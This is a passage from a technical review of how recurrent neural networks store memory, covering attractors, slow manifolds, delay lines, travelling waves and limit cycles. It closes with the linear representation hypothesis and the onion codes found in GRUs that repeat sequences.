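All four networks have fewer attractors than intents, but their states after the last word form seven well-separated clusters, each closely aligned with the readout weights for its intent. In the 16-unit GRU, at least four of these clusters have no attractor of their own. The network may work without them because the requests are short and it outputs its answer immediately after the last word. Running the network on blank input after the request would show whether the answer lasts.

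Low dimensionality can also mean that a network has failed to separate the classes. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained a GRU on airline enquiries, where almost three-quarters of the examples have the same intent. On the 16 intents they could test, nine components captured 95% of the variance, compared with the predicted $N-1 = 15$ dimensions. But many of the rare intents had merged into one region, and the network misclassified every test example of an intent that had only six training examples. Comparing the number of dimensions with $N-1$ is only useful if the network separates the classes.

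### Choosing which input to integrate

In the task of Mante and colleagues, a cue tells monkeys whether to judge the motion or the colour of moving, coloured dots. In the recordings, strong motion that the monkeys should ignore moved the population's state further along the motion axis than moderate motion that they should use, yet the strong motion had almost no effect on their choices. This is hard to reconcile with a network that blocks the irrelevant input before it reaches the integrator.

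Mante and colleagues also considered whether the cue changes the direction in which the input pushes the state or the direction that represents the choice. In the recordings, both directions stayed nearly the same across the two contexts, though the evidence is weaker for colour in the monkey whose colour and choice patterns were not separable.

They then trained a network on noisy motion and colour inputs, with two more inputs to signal the context. The network had to output +1 or −1 at the end of each trial. With the sensory inputs off, it has a line of fixed points in the motion context and a separate line in the colour context. Each line has an attractor at each end, one for each choice. At every point on the lines, one eigenvalue is close to zero and the others are strongly negative, as a line attractor requires in continuous time.

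As described earlier, the network ignores the irrelevant input because the cue rotates the slow mode's left eigenvector, which Mante and colleagues call the selection vector, until it is orthogonal to that input. The direction of the line hardly changes.

The two linear units that illustrated left and right eigenvectors earlier can reproduce this mechanism. Their line attractor is the first unit's axis. Let a motion pulse add (1, 1) to the state and a colour pulse add (1, −1). Both pulses initially move the state the same distance along the line. The two contexts differ in the sign of one weight:

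| | Motion context | Colour context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rows of the Jacobian | (1, ½), (0, ½) | (1, −½), (0, ½) |
| Left eigenvector | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| After a motion pulse, the state approaches | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| After a colour pulse, the state approaches | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

In the motion context, a motion pulse takes the state through (1.5, 0.5) and (1.75, 0.25), so its effect along the line doubles. In the colour context, the same pulse takes the state through (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25), and the effect disappears. The two cases differ only in what the network does after the pulse.

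Mante and colleagues found the same behaviour when they started their network at its fixed points and gave it brief pulses. Motion pulses moved the state a similar distance along the line in both contexts. Afterwards, the recurrent dynamics increased this movement in the motion context and reversed it in the colour context. The linearised system predicted these responses well.

This way of selecting inputs also works without a line attractor. Mante and colleagues trained another network without noise and only on strong signals, so the task didn't require adding up evidence for long. The network developed a saddle point between two attractors instead of a line attractor, but the saddle's left eigenvector still selected the relevant input. Whether a line attractor appears can therefore depend on how much averaging the training task requires.

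It is less clear that the monkeys' brains use the same mechanism. In the trained network, the motion and colour signals last as long as the inputs do, but in the recordings they fade before the dots disappear. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, co-authored by Mante, fits linear models to the recordings. A model in which context changes the recurrent dynamics fits as well as one in which context slightly changes the inputs. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* cites later work with rats that also concluded that existing recordings can't distinguish changes in the selection vector from changes in the input.

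### Storing two values

When a new pulse arrives, the moving-average network of Sussillo and Barak must discard the older of its two stored values. An ideal solution would be a plane attractor with one dimension for each stored value.

The network instead uses a sheet of slow points. At each of these points, two modes have eigenvalues close to zero and the other 98 decay quickly. The strict search found two much slower points, probably true fixed points, that control the drift along the sheet. Within the sheet, one attracts from all directions, and the other is a saddle that attracts along one direction and repels along another.

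The mean squared errors of the chain of linear systems correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 for storing the new pulse and 0.27 for shifting the previous one, so the chain describes storing much better than shifting.

Sussillo and Barak then tested whether the sheet depends on finely tuned weights. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent weights and repeated the analysis. The sheet stayed in roughly the same place, but the dynamics at all its points were faster, and a new fixed point appeared away from it. The output drifted more, but its mean squared error was still below 0.01 on average.

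A rough calculation shows why the network still worked. If the Jacobian is close to normal, noise of this size typically moves an eigenvalue by no more than about 0.006. A mode that would otherwise store a value perfectly would then have a time constant of about 170 seconds, much longer than a trial of about 30 seconds. In a strongly non-normal network, the same noise could move the eigenvalues further.

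Other tasks can lead to a plane attractor less directly. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, gave networks noisy observations of a hidden point in a plane and trained them to report which side of several lines the point was on, but not its position. They found that networks trained on enough lines store an estimate of the point's position in a two-dimensional continuous attractor.

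They prove that an optimal network must contain this estimate if there is noise and the lines are not all parallel. The probability that the point lies above a line shows how far the estimate is from that line, and distances from two non-parallel lines determine a position. Without noise, the probabilities would all be 0 or 1 and would reveal only which side of each line the point is on. The theorem concerns what information the state contains, so it doesn't show that the network must store this information in an attractor. The evidence for an attractor comes from the trained networks.

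### Almost any change destroys a continuous attractor

The need for fine tuning is the main objection to continuous attractors as an explanation, since almost any change to the weights moves the critical eigenvalue off the stability boundary. Ságodi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two units that inhibit each other:

$$\dot{h}_1 = -h_1 + \max(0,\,1 - w h_2), \qquad \dot{h}_2 = -h_2 + \max(0,\,1 - w h_1)$$

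When $w = 1$, the fixed points include every state on the line segment $h_1 + h_2 = 1$ with $h_1, h_2 \ge 0$. Between the ends of the segment, the eigenvalues are 0 along it and −2 across it, so the segment is a line attractor.

When both units are active, the eigenvalue along the line is $w - 1$. With $w = 0.99$ it is −0.01, and every state converges to a single attractor in the middle. With $w = 1.01$ it is +0.01, so the middle becomes a saddle and the system has two attractors, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Changing the weights by 1% therefore turns a memory for any value between 0 and 1 into a memory for only one or two values.

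The change matters much less over a short time. With $w = 1.01$, a stored value of $h_1 = 0.6$ becomes only 0.61 after ten time units, and takes about 160 time units to get close to 1. States that start off the old line still approach it in about half a time unit, then drift slowly along a nearby line. This system could therefore serve as an integrator in a task that lasts ten time units.

Ságodi and colleagues explain this with a theorem of Fenichel, which they call the persistent manifold theorem. Suppose a smooth system has a continuous attractor of finite extent, and all the modes pointing away from it decay at rates well above zero. After any sufficiently small change, the system still has an attracting surface of the same shape nearby. States on this surface stay on it, though they may leave at an edge. The change can destroy the fixed points, but it leaves a slow manifold where they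 were.

Let $y$ be the position along the surface and $z$ the position across it. For a change of size $\epsilon$, the dynamics have the form

$$\dot{y} = \epsilon\, g(y,z,\epsilon), \qquad \dot{z} = h(y,z,\epsilon)$$

Movement along the surface is proportional to the size of the change, while the return to the surface stays fast. The theorem doesn't specify how small the change has to be. For systems with a kink, it also requires an extra condition, which the two-unit example above satisfies.

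The theorem also explains what happens when the weights of more complicated models change. Ságodi and colleagues studied a six-neuron model of the fruit fly's sense of direction, in which the fixed points form a hexagon. Random changes to the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.1, left between 2 and 12 fixed points. The number depended on which weights changed and in which direction, but within a certain range the size of the change made no difference. The closed loop remained each time.

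To say how good the remaining memory is, they derive a limit on the error. If $v_{max}$ is the highest speed anywhere on the slow manifold, then

$$\text{average error after time } t \;\le\; t\,v_{max}$$

The average is over all starting positions. The error is bounded because a state can't move further than its maximum speed multiplied by the time. In the two-unit example with $w = 1.01$, $h_1$ changes by at most about 0.005 per time unit, so after ten time units its error can't exceed 0.05. The stored value of 0.6 was off by only 0.01. The bound becomes useless over long times because it grows larger than the manifold, and the error can't exceed the manifold's size anyway.

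The same speed measures how far a network is from having a continuous attractor. Ságodi and colleagues prove that, under the theorem's conditions, a change to the dynamics no larger than $v_{max}$ would turn the slow manifold into an exact continuous attractor. Reporting the highest speed on the manifold and the length of the task is therefore more informative than saying only that a network has a continuous attractor.

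### Equal scores can hide different memories

Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on two tasks that require remembering an angle. The network has to track a heading from its angular velocity in one task, and remember the position of a target on a circle in the other. They used five kinds of network, including LSTMs and GRUs, with 64, 128 or 256 units, and added noise to the states during training.

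The slow manifold was found by running the networks without input, keeping the slow parts of the trajectories and fitting a closed curve to them. Attractors and saddles were then located where the flow along the curve changes direction. Such a point is an attractor if the flow converges on it from both sides, and a saddle if the flow moves away from it on both sides.

All the solutions had a slow manifold. In most, it was a ring on which attractors and saddles alternate. They have to alternate because the flow must separate somewhere between two neighbouring attractors. A ring with no fixed points is a limit cycle, and the stored angle slowly rotates. Some networks had a more complicated arrangement, a slow torus around a repelling ring.

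The networks trained on trials of 256 steps, and many had similar errors at that length. Over longer times their errors were very different, because each stored angle drifts to the nearest attractor and stays there. If a ring has $k$ evenly spaced attractors with saddles halfway between them, the final error is at most $180/k$ degrees and averages $90/k$:

| Slow manifold | Largest error after 256 steps, at most 0.005° per step | Average error in the long run |
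| --- | --- | --- |
| Ring with 20 attractors | 1.3° | 4.5° |
| Ring with 4 attractors | 1.3° | 22.5° |
| Ring with 1 attractor | 1.3° | 90° |

A test at 256 steps couldn't distinguish these three networks. In the trained networks, the average long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, as this calculation predicts. The ring that Marraffa and colleagues reduced to one stable and one unstable fixed point belongs in the last row.

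The number of fixed points and the maximum speed are therefore both worth reporting, because the maximum speed bounds the error during the task and the fixed points determine what information remains afterwards. Simulating the network for many times its training length is a simple way to check both.

A network can remember a continuous value without a slow manifold. For example, a chain can pass the value from one group of units to the next, so that the activity storing it keeps changing. Ságodi and colleagues used linear readouts and added noise during training, and both choices favour a slow manifold, so their experiments don't show that every such memory needs one.

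### Divisive normalization

If training only ever finds approximate continuous attractors, the architecture might affect how good the approximation is. Gu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, tested an operation that neuroscientists have observed in many parts of the cortex. In divisive normalization, the activity of a group of neurons divides each neuron's input. Leaving out noise, their network is

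$$\tau_R\,\dot{R} = -R + \frac{Jf(R) + I}{\eta + G}, \qquad \tau_G\,\dot{G} = -G + Wf(R)$$

Here $R$ is the activity of the units that store the memory, $I$ is the input and $G$ is the activity of inhibitory units that follow $R$. The division is elementwise, $\eta$ prevents division by zero, and $J$ and $W$ are positive weights.

Division can produce a line attractor. Suppose two units each excite only themselves, with weight 2, and share the divisor $1 + R_1 + R_2$. A unit's activity is steady when the divisor equals 2, so every state with $R_1 + R_2 = 1$ is a fixed point. If the total exceeds 1, the larger divisor reduces both units' activity until the total returns to 1. The ratio between them doesn't change, so it can store a value.

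The weights still need tuning, though. If the first unit's weight is 2.02 instead of 2, the ratio $R_1/R_2$ grows by about 1% per time unit, and the second unit's activity eventually falls to nearly zero. Continuous attractors are still fragile with division, but division may make it easier for training to get close to one.

Gu and colleagues used the same two angle tasks as Ságodi and colleagues. Their networks formed a reliable ring in about 90% of training runs, compared with less than half for GRUs and LSTMs. On the task of remembering a target, the fixed points on the ring were nearly all marginal, neither clearly attracting nor repelling along it. The maximum speed was between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. The recurrent weights were also much lower-dimensional. In 256-unit networks trained on the heading task, 35 to 38 dimensions accounted for 99% of the weights' squared size, compared with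 more than 240 in the GRUs and LSTMs.

The GRUs and LSTMs failed to learn the target task at all, which Gu and colleagues attribute to a structural bias towards separate attractors. But both architectures can hold a continuous value if their gates stay fully open or closed, as the LSTM counter shows. Training in this set-up therefore failed to find a solution that the architectures can represent.

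A more direct test replaced division with subtraction, taking the inhibitory activity $G$ away from the input. This barely changed the fixed points on the target task, where the network receives no input during the delay. On the heading task, where velocity input keeps moving the state, the ring broke up into many separate attractors. Networks with division had more saddles than attractors on this task, along with marginal points and limit cycles. Attractors and saddles must alternate on a simple ring, so some attractors were probably weak enough to count as marginal, or some saddles were not on the ring.

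A flatter ring can be worse at storing an angle over long delays. Gu and colleagues found that noise makes the stored angle wander in networks with division, while the separate attractors in networks with subtraction hold it in place. If noise moves the angle on a perfectly flat ring by a typical 0.5° per step in a random direction, the typical error is 8° after 256 steps and 50° after 10,000. A ring with eight attractors has an average error of about 11° regardless of the delay, provided the noise is too weak to push the state past a saddle.

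## Recognising memory held in changing activity

Attractors and slow manifolds store information by keeping the state close to where an input moved it. A network can also store information while its state keeps changing, as long as different inputs lead to different states. It can pass the information from one group of units to the next, carry it in a wave that travels across the units, or hold it in the phase of an oscillation.

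### A delay line for three items

A delay line is a chain of units in which each unit copies the previous unit's last value. With three linear units, the update is

$$h_t = S\,h_{t-1} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}x_t, \qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$S$ is a shift matrix. It moves every entry of the state down one place and discards the last. If the inputs are $a$, $b$ and $c$, followed by zeros, the states are:

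| Step | Input | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a | (a, 0, 0) |
| 2 | b | (b, a, 0) |
| 3 | c | (c, b, a) |
| 4 | 0 | (0, c, b) |
| 5 | 0 | (0, 0, c) |
| 6 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |

Each item stays in the network for three steps, and a readout from the third unit gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ in order.

A fixed-point search would miss this memory. With zero input, the only fixed point is the origin, and all three eigenvalues of $S$ are zero, which corresponds to a time constant of zero steps. A chain of 100 units also has only zero eigenvalues, but it remembers for 100 steps. Loosening the speed threshold for slow points doesn't help, because the step from $(a,0,0)$ to $(0,a,0)$ is larger than the stored value.

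The powers of the matrix do reveal the memory. An input from $k$ steps ago contributes its value times the vector $S^k(1,0,0)^T$, which has length 1 for $k = 0$, 1 and 2 and length 0 for larger $k$. In a nonlinear network, the analyst has to multiply the Jacobians along the trajectory, since the Jacobian at a distant fixed point may be very different.

### Travelling waves

Connecting the last unit back to the first turns the line into a ring. The state $(c,b,a)$ becomes $(a,c,b)$, then $(b,a,c)$, then $(c,b,a)$ again. The eigenvalues are 1 and $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$, all with magnitude one, so the ring can hold its items indefinitely. But a fourth input would be added to the first item as that item returns to the first unit.

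Keller, Welling and colleagues (2023), in *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning*, built a network around such rings. Each unit's next value depends on its own value, with weight $1-\nu$, and its neighbour's, with weight $\nu$, where $\nu$ is the speed of the wave in units per step. At $\nu = 1$, the activity shifts by one unit per step without changing shape. At $\nu = 0.5$, a bump of activity on a three-unit ring blurs because the differences between the units halve at every step, leaving only their average. They started training from $\nu = 1$.

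The copy task presents ten items from eight categories, then a blank delay, then a signal to reproduce the items in order. The wave network had six rings of 100 units. The comparison networks were ordinary ReLU networks whose recurrent weights start as the identity matrix, so that activity initially stays where it is. The wave network's loss was more than 100,000 times lower at delays of 0, 30 and 80 steps, even when the comparison network had 625 units and far more weights. The wave network still copied perfectly after 480 blank steps, while the comparison network had trouble beyond about ten.

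This is good evidence that a wave can store a sequence, but weaker evidence that training would produce such a wave, because the architecture already contains the rings. Waves did appear when the weights within the rings started at random, but the ring structure was still there.

A travelling wave appears as diagonal bands in a plot of activity over time when the units are plotted in ring order. In a two-dimensional Fourier transform of the plot, a wave of constant speed concentrates power along a line whose slope gives the speed. Most networks have no ring order, so the analyst must sort the units by the time of their peak activity. Sorting can make even random activity look like a sequence, so it's best to choose the order using half of the trials and plot the other half in that order.

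### Recalling several items in order

In the three-unit line, each unit stores the item at one position in the queue. In a trained network, a position is more likely to have its own subspace, a set of directions that many units share. For three items, the state is then

$$h = B_1z_1 + B_2z_2 + B_3z_3$$

Here $z_k$ is the code for the item at position $k$, and the columns of $B_k$ span that position's subspace. If all the columns are linearly independent, every item can be recovered exactly, even if the subspaces aren't at right angles.

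For example, suppose two positions have one dimension each, with $B_1 = (1,0)$ and $B_2 = (1,1)$. Storing 2 and 3 gives the state $(5,3)$. Projecting this onto $B_1$ gives 5, which mixes the two items. Solving for both items together recovers 2 and 3.

*Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) applies a change of basis of this kind to networks that must output a sequence repeatedly. The stored items overlap in the units' activity, but each can be seen separately in the new basis.

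The network still has to produce the items in the right order. A fixed linear readout can read one subspace and ignore the others, so the recurrent weights can move each item into that subspace when its turn comes. If $W$ is the recurrent matrix, this requires $WB_1 = B_2$ and $WB_2 = B_3$, with the readout at position 3. To repeat the sequence, the network also needs $WB_3 = B_1$. The subspaces then represent how soon each item is due rather than its original position.

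Alternatively, the items can stay in place while a separate signal, such as a counter, selects which one reaches the output. This requires a nonlinearity, because the signal must change how each item affects the output. Decoding the first item throughout recall would show whether it moves. A stronger test is to replace the code in one subspace with another item's code and check whether only the corresponding output changes.

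Storing each sequence position in a separate subspace can require many dimensions. Ten positions with eight dimensions each need 80. Small GRUs trained to repeat sequences can instead distinguish positions by the size of the activity.

### Phase and amplitude

A linear rotation whose eigenvalues have magnitude one preserves both the amplitude and the phase of a displacement. A limit cycle corrects errors in amplitude, so only the phase can store information for long. Some of the modular-arithmetic networks described earlier store their running total in this phase.

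*Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes a memory that uses amplitude instead. Its networks compare two signals separated by a gap and store a property of the first, such as its frequency, in the amplitude of a temporary oscillation. Finding an oscillation therefore doesn't show whether its phase or its amplitude stores the information. Researchers can test this by changing each separately and checking which change affects the network's answer.

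### Telling moving memories from attractors

One useful test is to train a linear decoder to read the stored item at one moment during the delay and then apply it at other moments. The speed of the state and the network's behaviour over longer delays give further evidence. In idealized cases, the results should be:

| Mechanism | Decoder applied at another time | Speed during the delay | Delay longer than in training |
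| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate attractors | works once the state has settled | falls to zero | memory remains |
| Slow manifold | works with a slowly growing error | low | stored value drifts |
| Delay line | fails once the item has moved on | high | item is lost at the end of the line |
| Limit cycle or closed ring | fails, then works again after a full turn | doesn't fall to zero | activity repeats |

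The decoder should be trained on activity from a single time step. If the three-unit line holds only one item, the sum of its units equals that item at all three steps. A decoder trained on all the steps together could learn this sum, which would hide the item's movement between units. Storing several items at once avoids this problem because the sum then mixes them.

Speed is the least reliable of these signs when used alone. A network could store a number as constant activity along one direction while activity along another direction changes to track time. The overall state would then move quickly, but the decoder would still recover the number.

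### Slow points or limit cycles

Within a trial, two mechanisms can look almost identical. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained about 80,000 networks to find out when each appears. In the main task, a network of 100 tanh units receives one of two cues for 30 milliseconds. It must keep its outputs at zero for a delay of up to about 400 milliseconds, then turn on the matching output for 50 milliseconds. No signal marks the end of the delay, so the network must measure time as well as remember the cue.

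In the successful networks, the units became active one after another. Some networks moved slowly past a set of slow points, and others followed a limit cycle. Kurtkaya and colleagues distinguished the two by letting each network run for nine more trial lengths. The slow-point networks settled down, while the limit-cycle networks repeated their activity.

Their automatic classifier assigns every successful network to one of these two groups, so it can't reveal a third mechanism. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) reports four mechanisms among thousands of networks trained on a different memory task.

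The mechanism depended largely on the length of the delay and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With short delays and low learning rates, both slow-point and limit-cycle solutions appeared. Raising either one left only limit cycles, and raising it further stopped the networks from learning the task. The slow-point solutions also disappeared when the task was changed slightly so that the networks had to return their outputs to zero for 50 milliseconds after responding.

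A one-variable model helps explain the effect of the learning rate. Let $\dot{x} = x^2 + r$ near a slow point, where $r$ is the parameter that training adjusts. The state's escape to infinity represents the response, and it takes time $\pi/(2\sqrt{r})$ starting from $x = 0$. A delay of $T$ therefore needs $r = \pi^2/(4T^2)$.

Suppose that the response period is as long as the delay. If $r$ falls below a quarter of the correct value, the response comes after the trial has ended. Small changes in $r$ then make no difference to the error, so the gradient is zero and learning stops. Just above the correct value, the gradient is $2T^2/\pi^2$. A single step from there reaches the flat region if the learning rate exceeds

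$$\alpha_{slow} = \frac{3\pi^4}{32\,T^4}$$

The corresponding limit for a model with a limit cycle is

$$\alpha_{cycle} = \frac{1}{24\,T^2}$$

Doubling the delay lowers the limit on training step size by a factor of 16 for slow points and 4 for limit cycles. The two limits are equal at a delay of about 15 time constants, and at longer delays limit cycles allow larger training steps. If the response is much shorter than the delay, the powers of $T$ are 5 and 3 instead of 4 and 2. In the trained networks, the measured powers were 4.05 ± 0.10 for slow points and 2.72 ± 0.07 for limit cycles, both within the models' predicted ranges.

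The mechanism can also change during training. One network had a line of slow points after 40,000 passes through the data and a limit cycle after 130,000. It's therefore risky to infer from a single trained network that a task requires a particular mechanism. Having to time the response may favour changing activity, so the results may not apply to tasks in which a signal cues the response.

### Can oscillations help a network learn?

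Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, give a more general reason to expect oscillations. Gradient-based training relies on calculating how a small change in an earlier state would have affected a later one. At an attractor, that effect vanishes. In the one-unit memory with $w = 2$, a small change near a stored value shrinks to about a sixth of its size at every step, so less than a ten-millionth of it remains after ten steps. The network still stores its bit, but the gradient carries almost no information about what happened ten steps earlier.

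A continuous attractor avoids this problem because a displacement along it neither grows nor shrinks, but almost any change to the weights destroys the attractor. A limit cycle also preserves small displacements along its path, since pushing the state forward puts it ahead by a fixed amount of time. A stable limit cycle usually survives small changes to the weights, with a slightly different shape and period. Park and colleagues argue that limit cycles therefore support both memory and learning over unlimited times, as do quasi-periodic attractors, which combine oscillations whose periods have no common multiple.

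They conjecture that no other kind of dynamics is both robust and suitable for learning over unlimited spans of time. They report that initializing networks with such oscillations works better than standard initialization on tasks that require learning temporal patterns.

The stored value may still be lost even if the cycle survives a change to the weights, though. If the change speeds up the oscillation by 1%, the phase is 3.6 degrees ahead after one turn and half a turn ahead after 50. The network would need a reference oscillation that speeds up equally, or further training to correct the readout. The case against continuous attractors is also weaker for tasks of limited length, because a slow manifold remains after the weights change, and displacements along it may last until the task ends.

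### The costs of different memories

Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, compare mechanisms by their cost. In their simplest task, a linear network receives a pulse of size $z$ and must output $z$ after a delay $T$. Its output at other times doesn't matter. The network is

$$\dot{h} = -h + Wh + bu, \qquad y = c\cdot h$$

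where $u$ is the input, $b$ holds the input weights and $c$ is a readout vector of length 1. Among the networks that do the task, they look for the one that minimizes

$$\int_0^\infty |h|^2\,dt + \lambda\left(|W|^2 + |b|^2\right)$$

for an input of typical size. The first term measures total activity and the second measures the size of the weights.

A large $\lambda$ penalises large weights heavily. For delays of at least one time unit, the best solution is then a single slow mode that works almost like a line attractor. When $\lambda$ is small, the penalty falls mainly on activity, and a chain of units works well. The input starts as a tiny signal, grows as it passes along the chain, and becomes large only near the time of the readout.

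With $N$ units, the activity penalty can't be lower than $T/N$, and a long chain can achieve about $\pi T/N$. For $T = 10$ and $N = 50$, the chain's penalty is about 0.63. A line attractor that holds a value of 1 throughout the delay has a penalty of 10 by the readout.

The saving makes the memory more sensitive to noise. Let $q(t)$ be the derivative of the final output with respect to the state at time $t$. For an input of 1, the network's linearity means that $q(t)\cdot h(t) = 1$ throughout the delay, so a small state requires a large sensitivity. It follows that

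$$\int_0^T |h|^2\,dt\;\int_0^T |q|^2\,dt \;\ge\; T^2$$

The second integral is proportional to the variance that noise adds to the output. For the line attractor, both integrals are 10. If the first is at most 0.63, the second must be at least 159, so noise adds at least 16 times as much variance.

Such a chain is also hard to see with PCA. Activity is largest at the end of the chain, so a few directions account for most of the variance, while small signals in other directions determine the later output. In the numerically optimized networks, the rank of the weights grew as $\lambda$ fell, but the activity still looked low-dimensional. Adding a penalty for noise sensitivity made the other dimensions visible.

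Ordinary training from small weights favours a single direction but doesn't necessarily produce a stable memory. In Qian and Pehlevan's equations, the mode becomes unstable for delays longer than two time units unless the weights are constrained. For a delay of $T = 10$, its eigenvalue is about 0.15. The output grows from $0.23z$ to $z$ at the right moment, but it would reach about $4.4z$ after twice that delay.

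Nonlinear networks showed a similar trade-off. When networks of 80 tanh units had to remember one of two possible stimuli, those with a strong penalty on weights stored each stimulus at a stable fixed point. Below a critical value of $\lambda$, the fixed points disappeared and the networks stored the stimuli in changing activity. In separate work, Qian and Pehlevan trained networks to avoid solutions that earlier networks had found.

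In a final experiment, they trained 128-unit networks to reproduce one signal derived from recordings of mouse motor cortex during a memory task. They used 20 random starts for each of 21 combinations of $\lambda$ and noise. Networks with an intermediate $\lambda$ best predicted a later part of the signal that training had left out. As the penalty on activity grew relative to the penalty on weights, disturbing low-variance directions flipped more of the networks' choices, as experiments had found in the mice.

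They also tested the networks with a go cue that came 1.2 seconds late or not at all. Only networks trained with noise held their choice throughout the longer wait. A memory that fails when the delay is extended is therefore not necessarily a delay line, since the network may have been trained with too little noise.

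## Testing for representations that are not directions

Some small GRUs repeat sequences almost perfectly while encoding each item's position by magnitude. An analyst who looks only for directions would miss this code.

### The linear representation hypothesis

In a linear representation, each concept has its own direction or subspace of the state. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the state as a sum, $h = \sum_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th encoded concept. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode some concepts this way, and the strong form is that they encode all of them this way. A single counterexample therefore refutes the strong form.

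The weak form is well supported. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal among the features that single vectors predict, and changing the activity along those vectors reliably changes the corresponding behaviour. The same paper describes the strong form as almost certainly false for transformer language models.

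The sum does not determine whether a linear readout can recover the concepts from $h$. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore treats linear storage and linear access as separate claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

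### Swapping parts of the state

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine random tokens from a vocabulary of 30 and then repeat them. A special token marks the start of the repetition, after which each output becomes the network's next input. The 48-unit networks repeated 95% of test sequences exactly, the 64-unit networks 97%, and the larger ones practically all. The state at the end of the input must therefore contain all the tokens and their order.

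To find out how, the researchers used interchange interventions, which test whether a part of the state holds a particular variable. The analyst runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copies that part of the state from the source run into the base run, and lets the network continue. For example, if the base is k, d, m, c and the source is b, q, a, z, copying the parts that hold positions 1 and 3 should make the network output b, d, a, c. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases with the right output.

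The relevant part of the state is seldom a set of whole units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a rotation of the state that gives each variable its own coordinates. The network's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the rotation matrix $R$ until copying coordinates has the intended effect:

$$\hat{h} = R^{T}\big(m \odot R\,h^{source} + (1-m)\odot R\,h^{base}\big)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 for the coordinates that belong to the variable and 0 for the others, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication. Csordás and colleagues also learned the assignment of coordinates to positions, since a network might use more coordinates for early positions, which every sequence fills.

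### Three hypotheses

The first hypothesis was that each position has its own subspace.

The second was that each pair of adjacent tokens has one. A pair code suits a network that receives its own outputs because, after producing b, the network can look for the stored pair that begins with b and output the second member. The network needs another mechanism when a token occurs twice. Replacing one token in the middle of a sequence means replacing two pairs.

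The third hypothesis was that each token has one direction, whatever its position, and that the size of the activity along this direction marks the position. Copying coordinates can't test this, because all positions share the same ones. The researchers instead replaced the token at position $j$ by adding a scaled difference:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{new} - e_{old}), \qquad s_j = \alpha\gamma^{j} + \beta j + \kappa$$

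Training the intervention gives each token a vector $e$ and fits the four vectors $\alpha$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\kappa$, which have one entry per unit. The accuracies, averaged over five networks of each size, were:

| Intervention | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subspace per position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace per adjacent pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
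| Shared direction, scaled by position | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With 64 units, only the third intervention works. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, so that the scale rose by the same amount at every position, accuracy was only 21%.

The two scores of 1.00 at 1,024 units aren't evidence of two different codes. Any network with a subspace for each position passes the pair test, because the pair intervention copies everything the single-position intervention copies, plus the neighbouring tokens.

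Csordás and colleagues tested whether DAS fails on small states, which could have explained the zeros for small networks. They trained other GRUs that received only blank tokens while repeating. In these networks, the pair intervention reached 0.95 at 64 units, so DAS can find subspaces in a state of that size.

### Peeling an onion

A small example shows how size can encode order. Let the vocabulary be a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and let the scales for the three positions be 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence a, b, a gives the state

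$$(1,0) + 0.1\,(0,1) + 0.01\,(1,0) = (1.01,\ 0.1)$$

The network outputs the token with the largest entry, receives that token as its next input, and subtracts it at the current scale:

| State | Output | Subtract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1.01, 0.1) | a | (1, 0) |
| (0.01, 0.1) | b | (0, 0.1) |
| (0.01, 0) | a | (0.01, 0) |

Csordás and colleagues call such codes onion representations because each subtraction uncovers the next token. Changing the last token to b requires subtracting 0.01 from the first entry and adding it to the second. The state becomes (1, 0.11), which decodes as a, b, b.

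No linear readout can recover the last token. Across the eight possible sequences, the first entry is 1.11, 1.10, 1.01, 1.00, 0.11, 0.10, 0.01 or 0, and the two entries always add up to 1.11, so all eight states lie on a line. The last token alternates between a and b along that line, so a single threshold can't separate the two. A linear readout can recover only the first token, since the first entry is above 0.5 only when that token is a. The code resembles decimal notation, with each token stored in its own digit.

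Whether an onion code refutes the strong hypothesis depends on the definition of linearity. The state is still a sum of vectors, with 0.01 times (1, 0) standing for "a in third place", so it satisfies the formula $h = \sum_i c_i$. But "a in first place" has the same direction, and a linear readout can't separate the two. The code is therefore a counterexample if linearity requires separate directions or linear access, which most analyses rely on. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, and this example supports that view.

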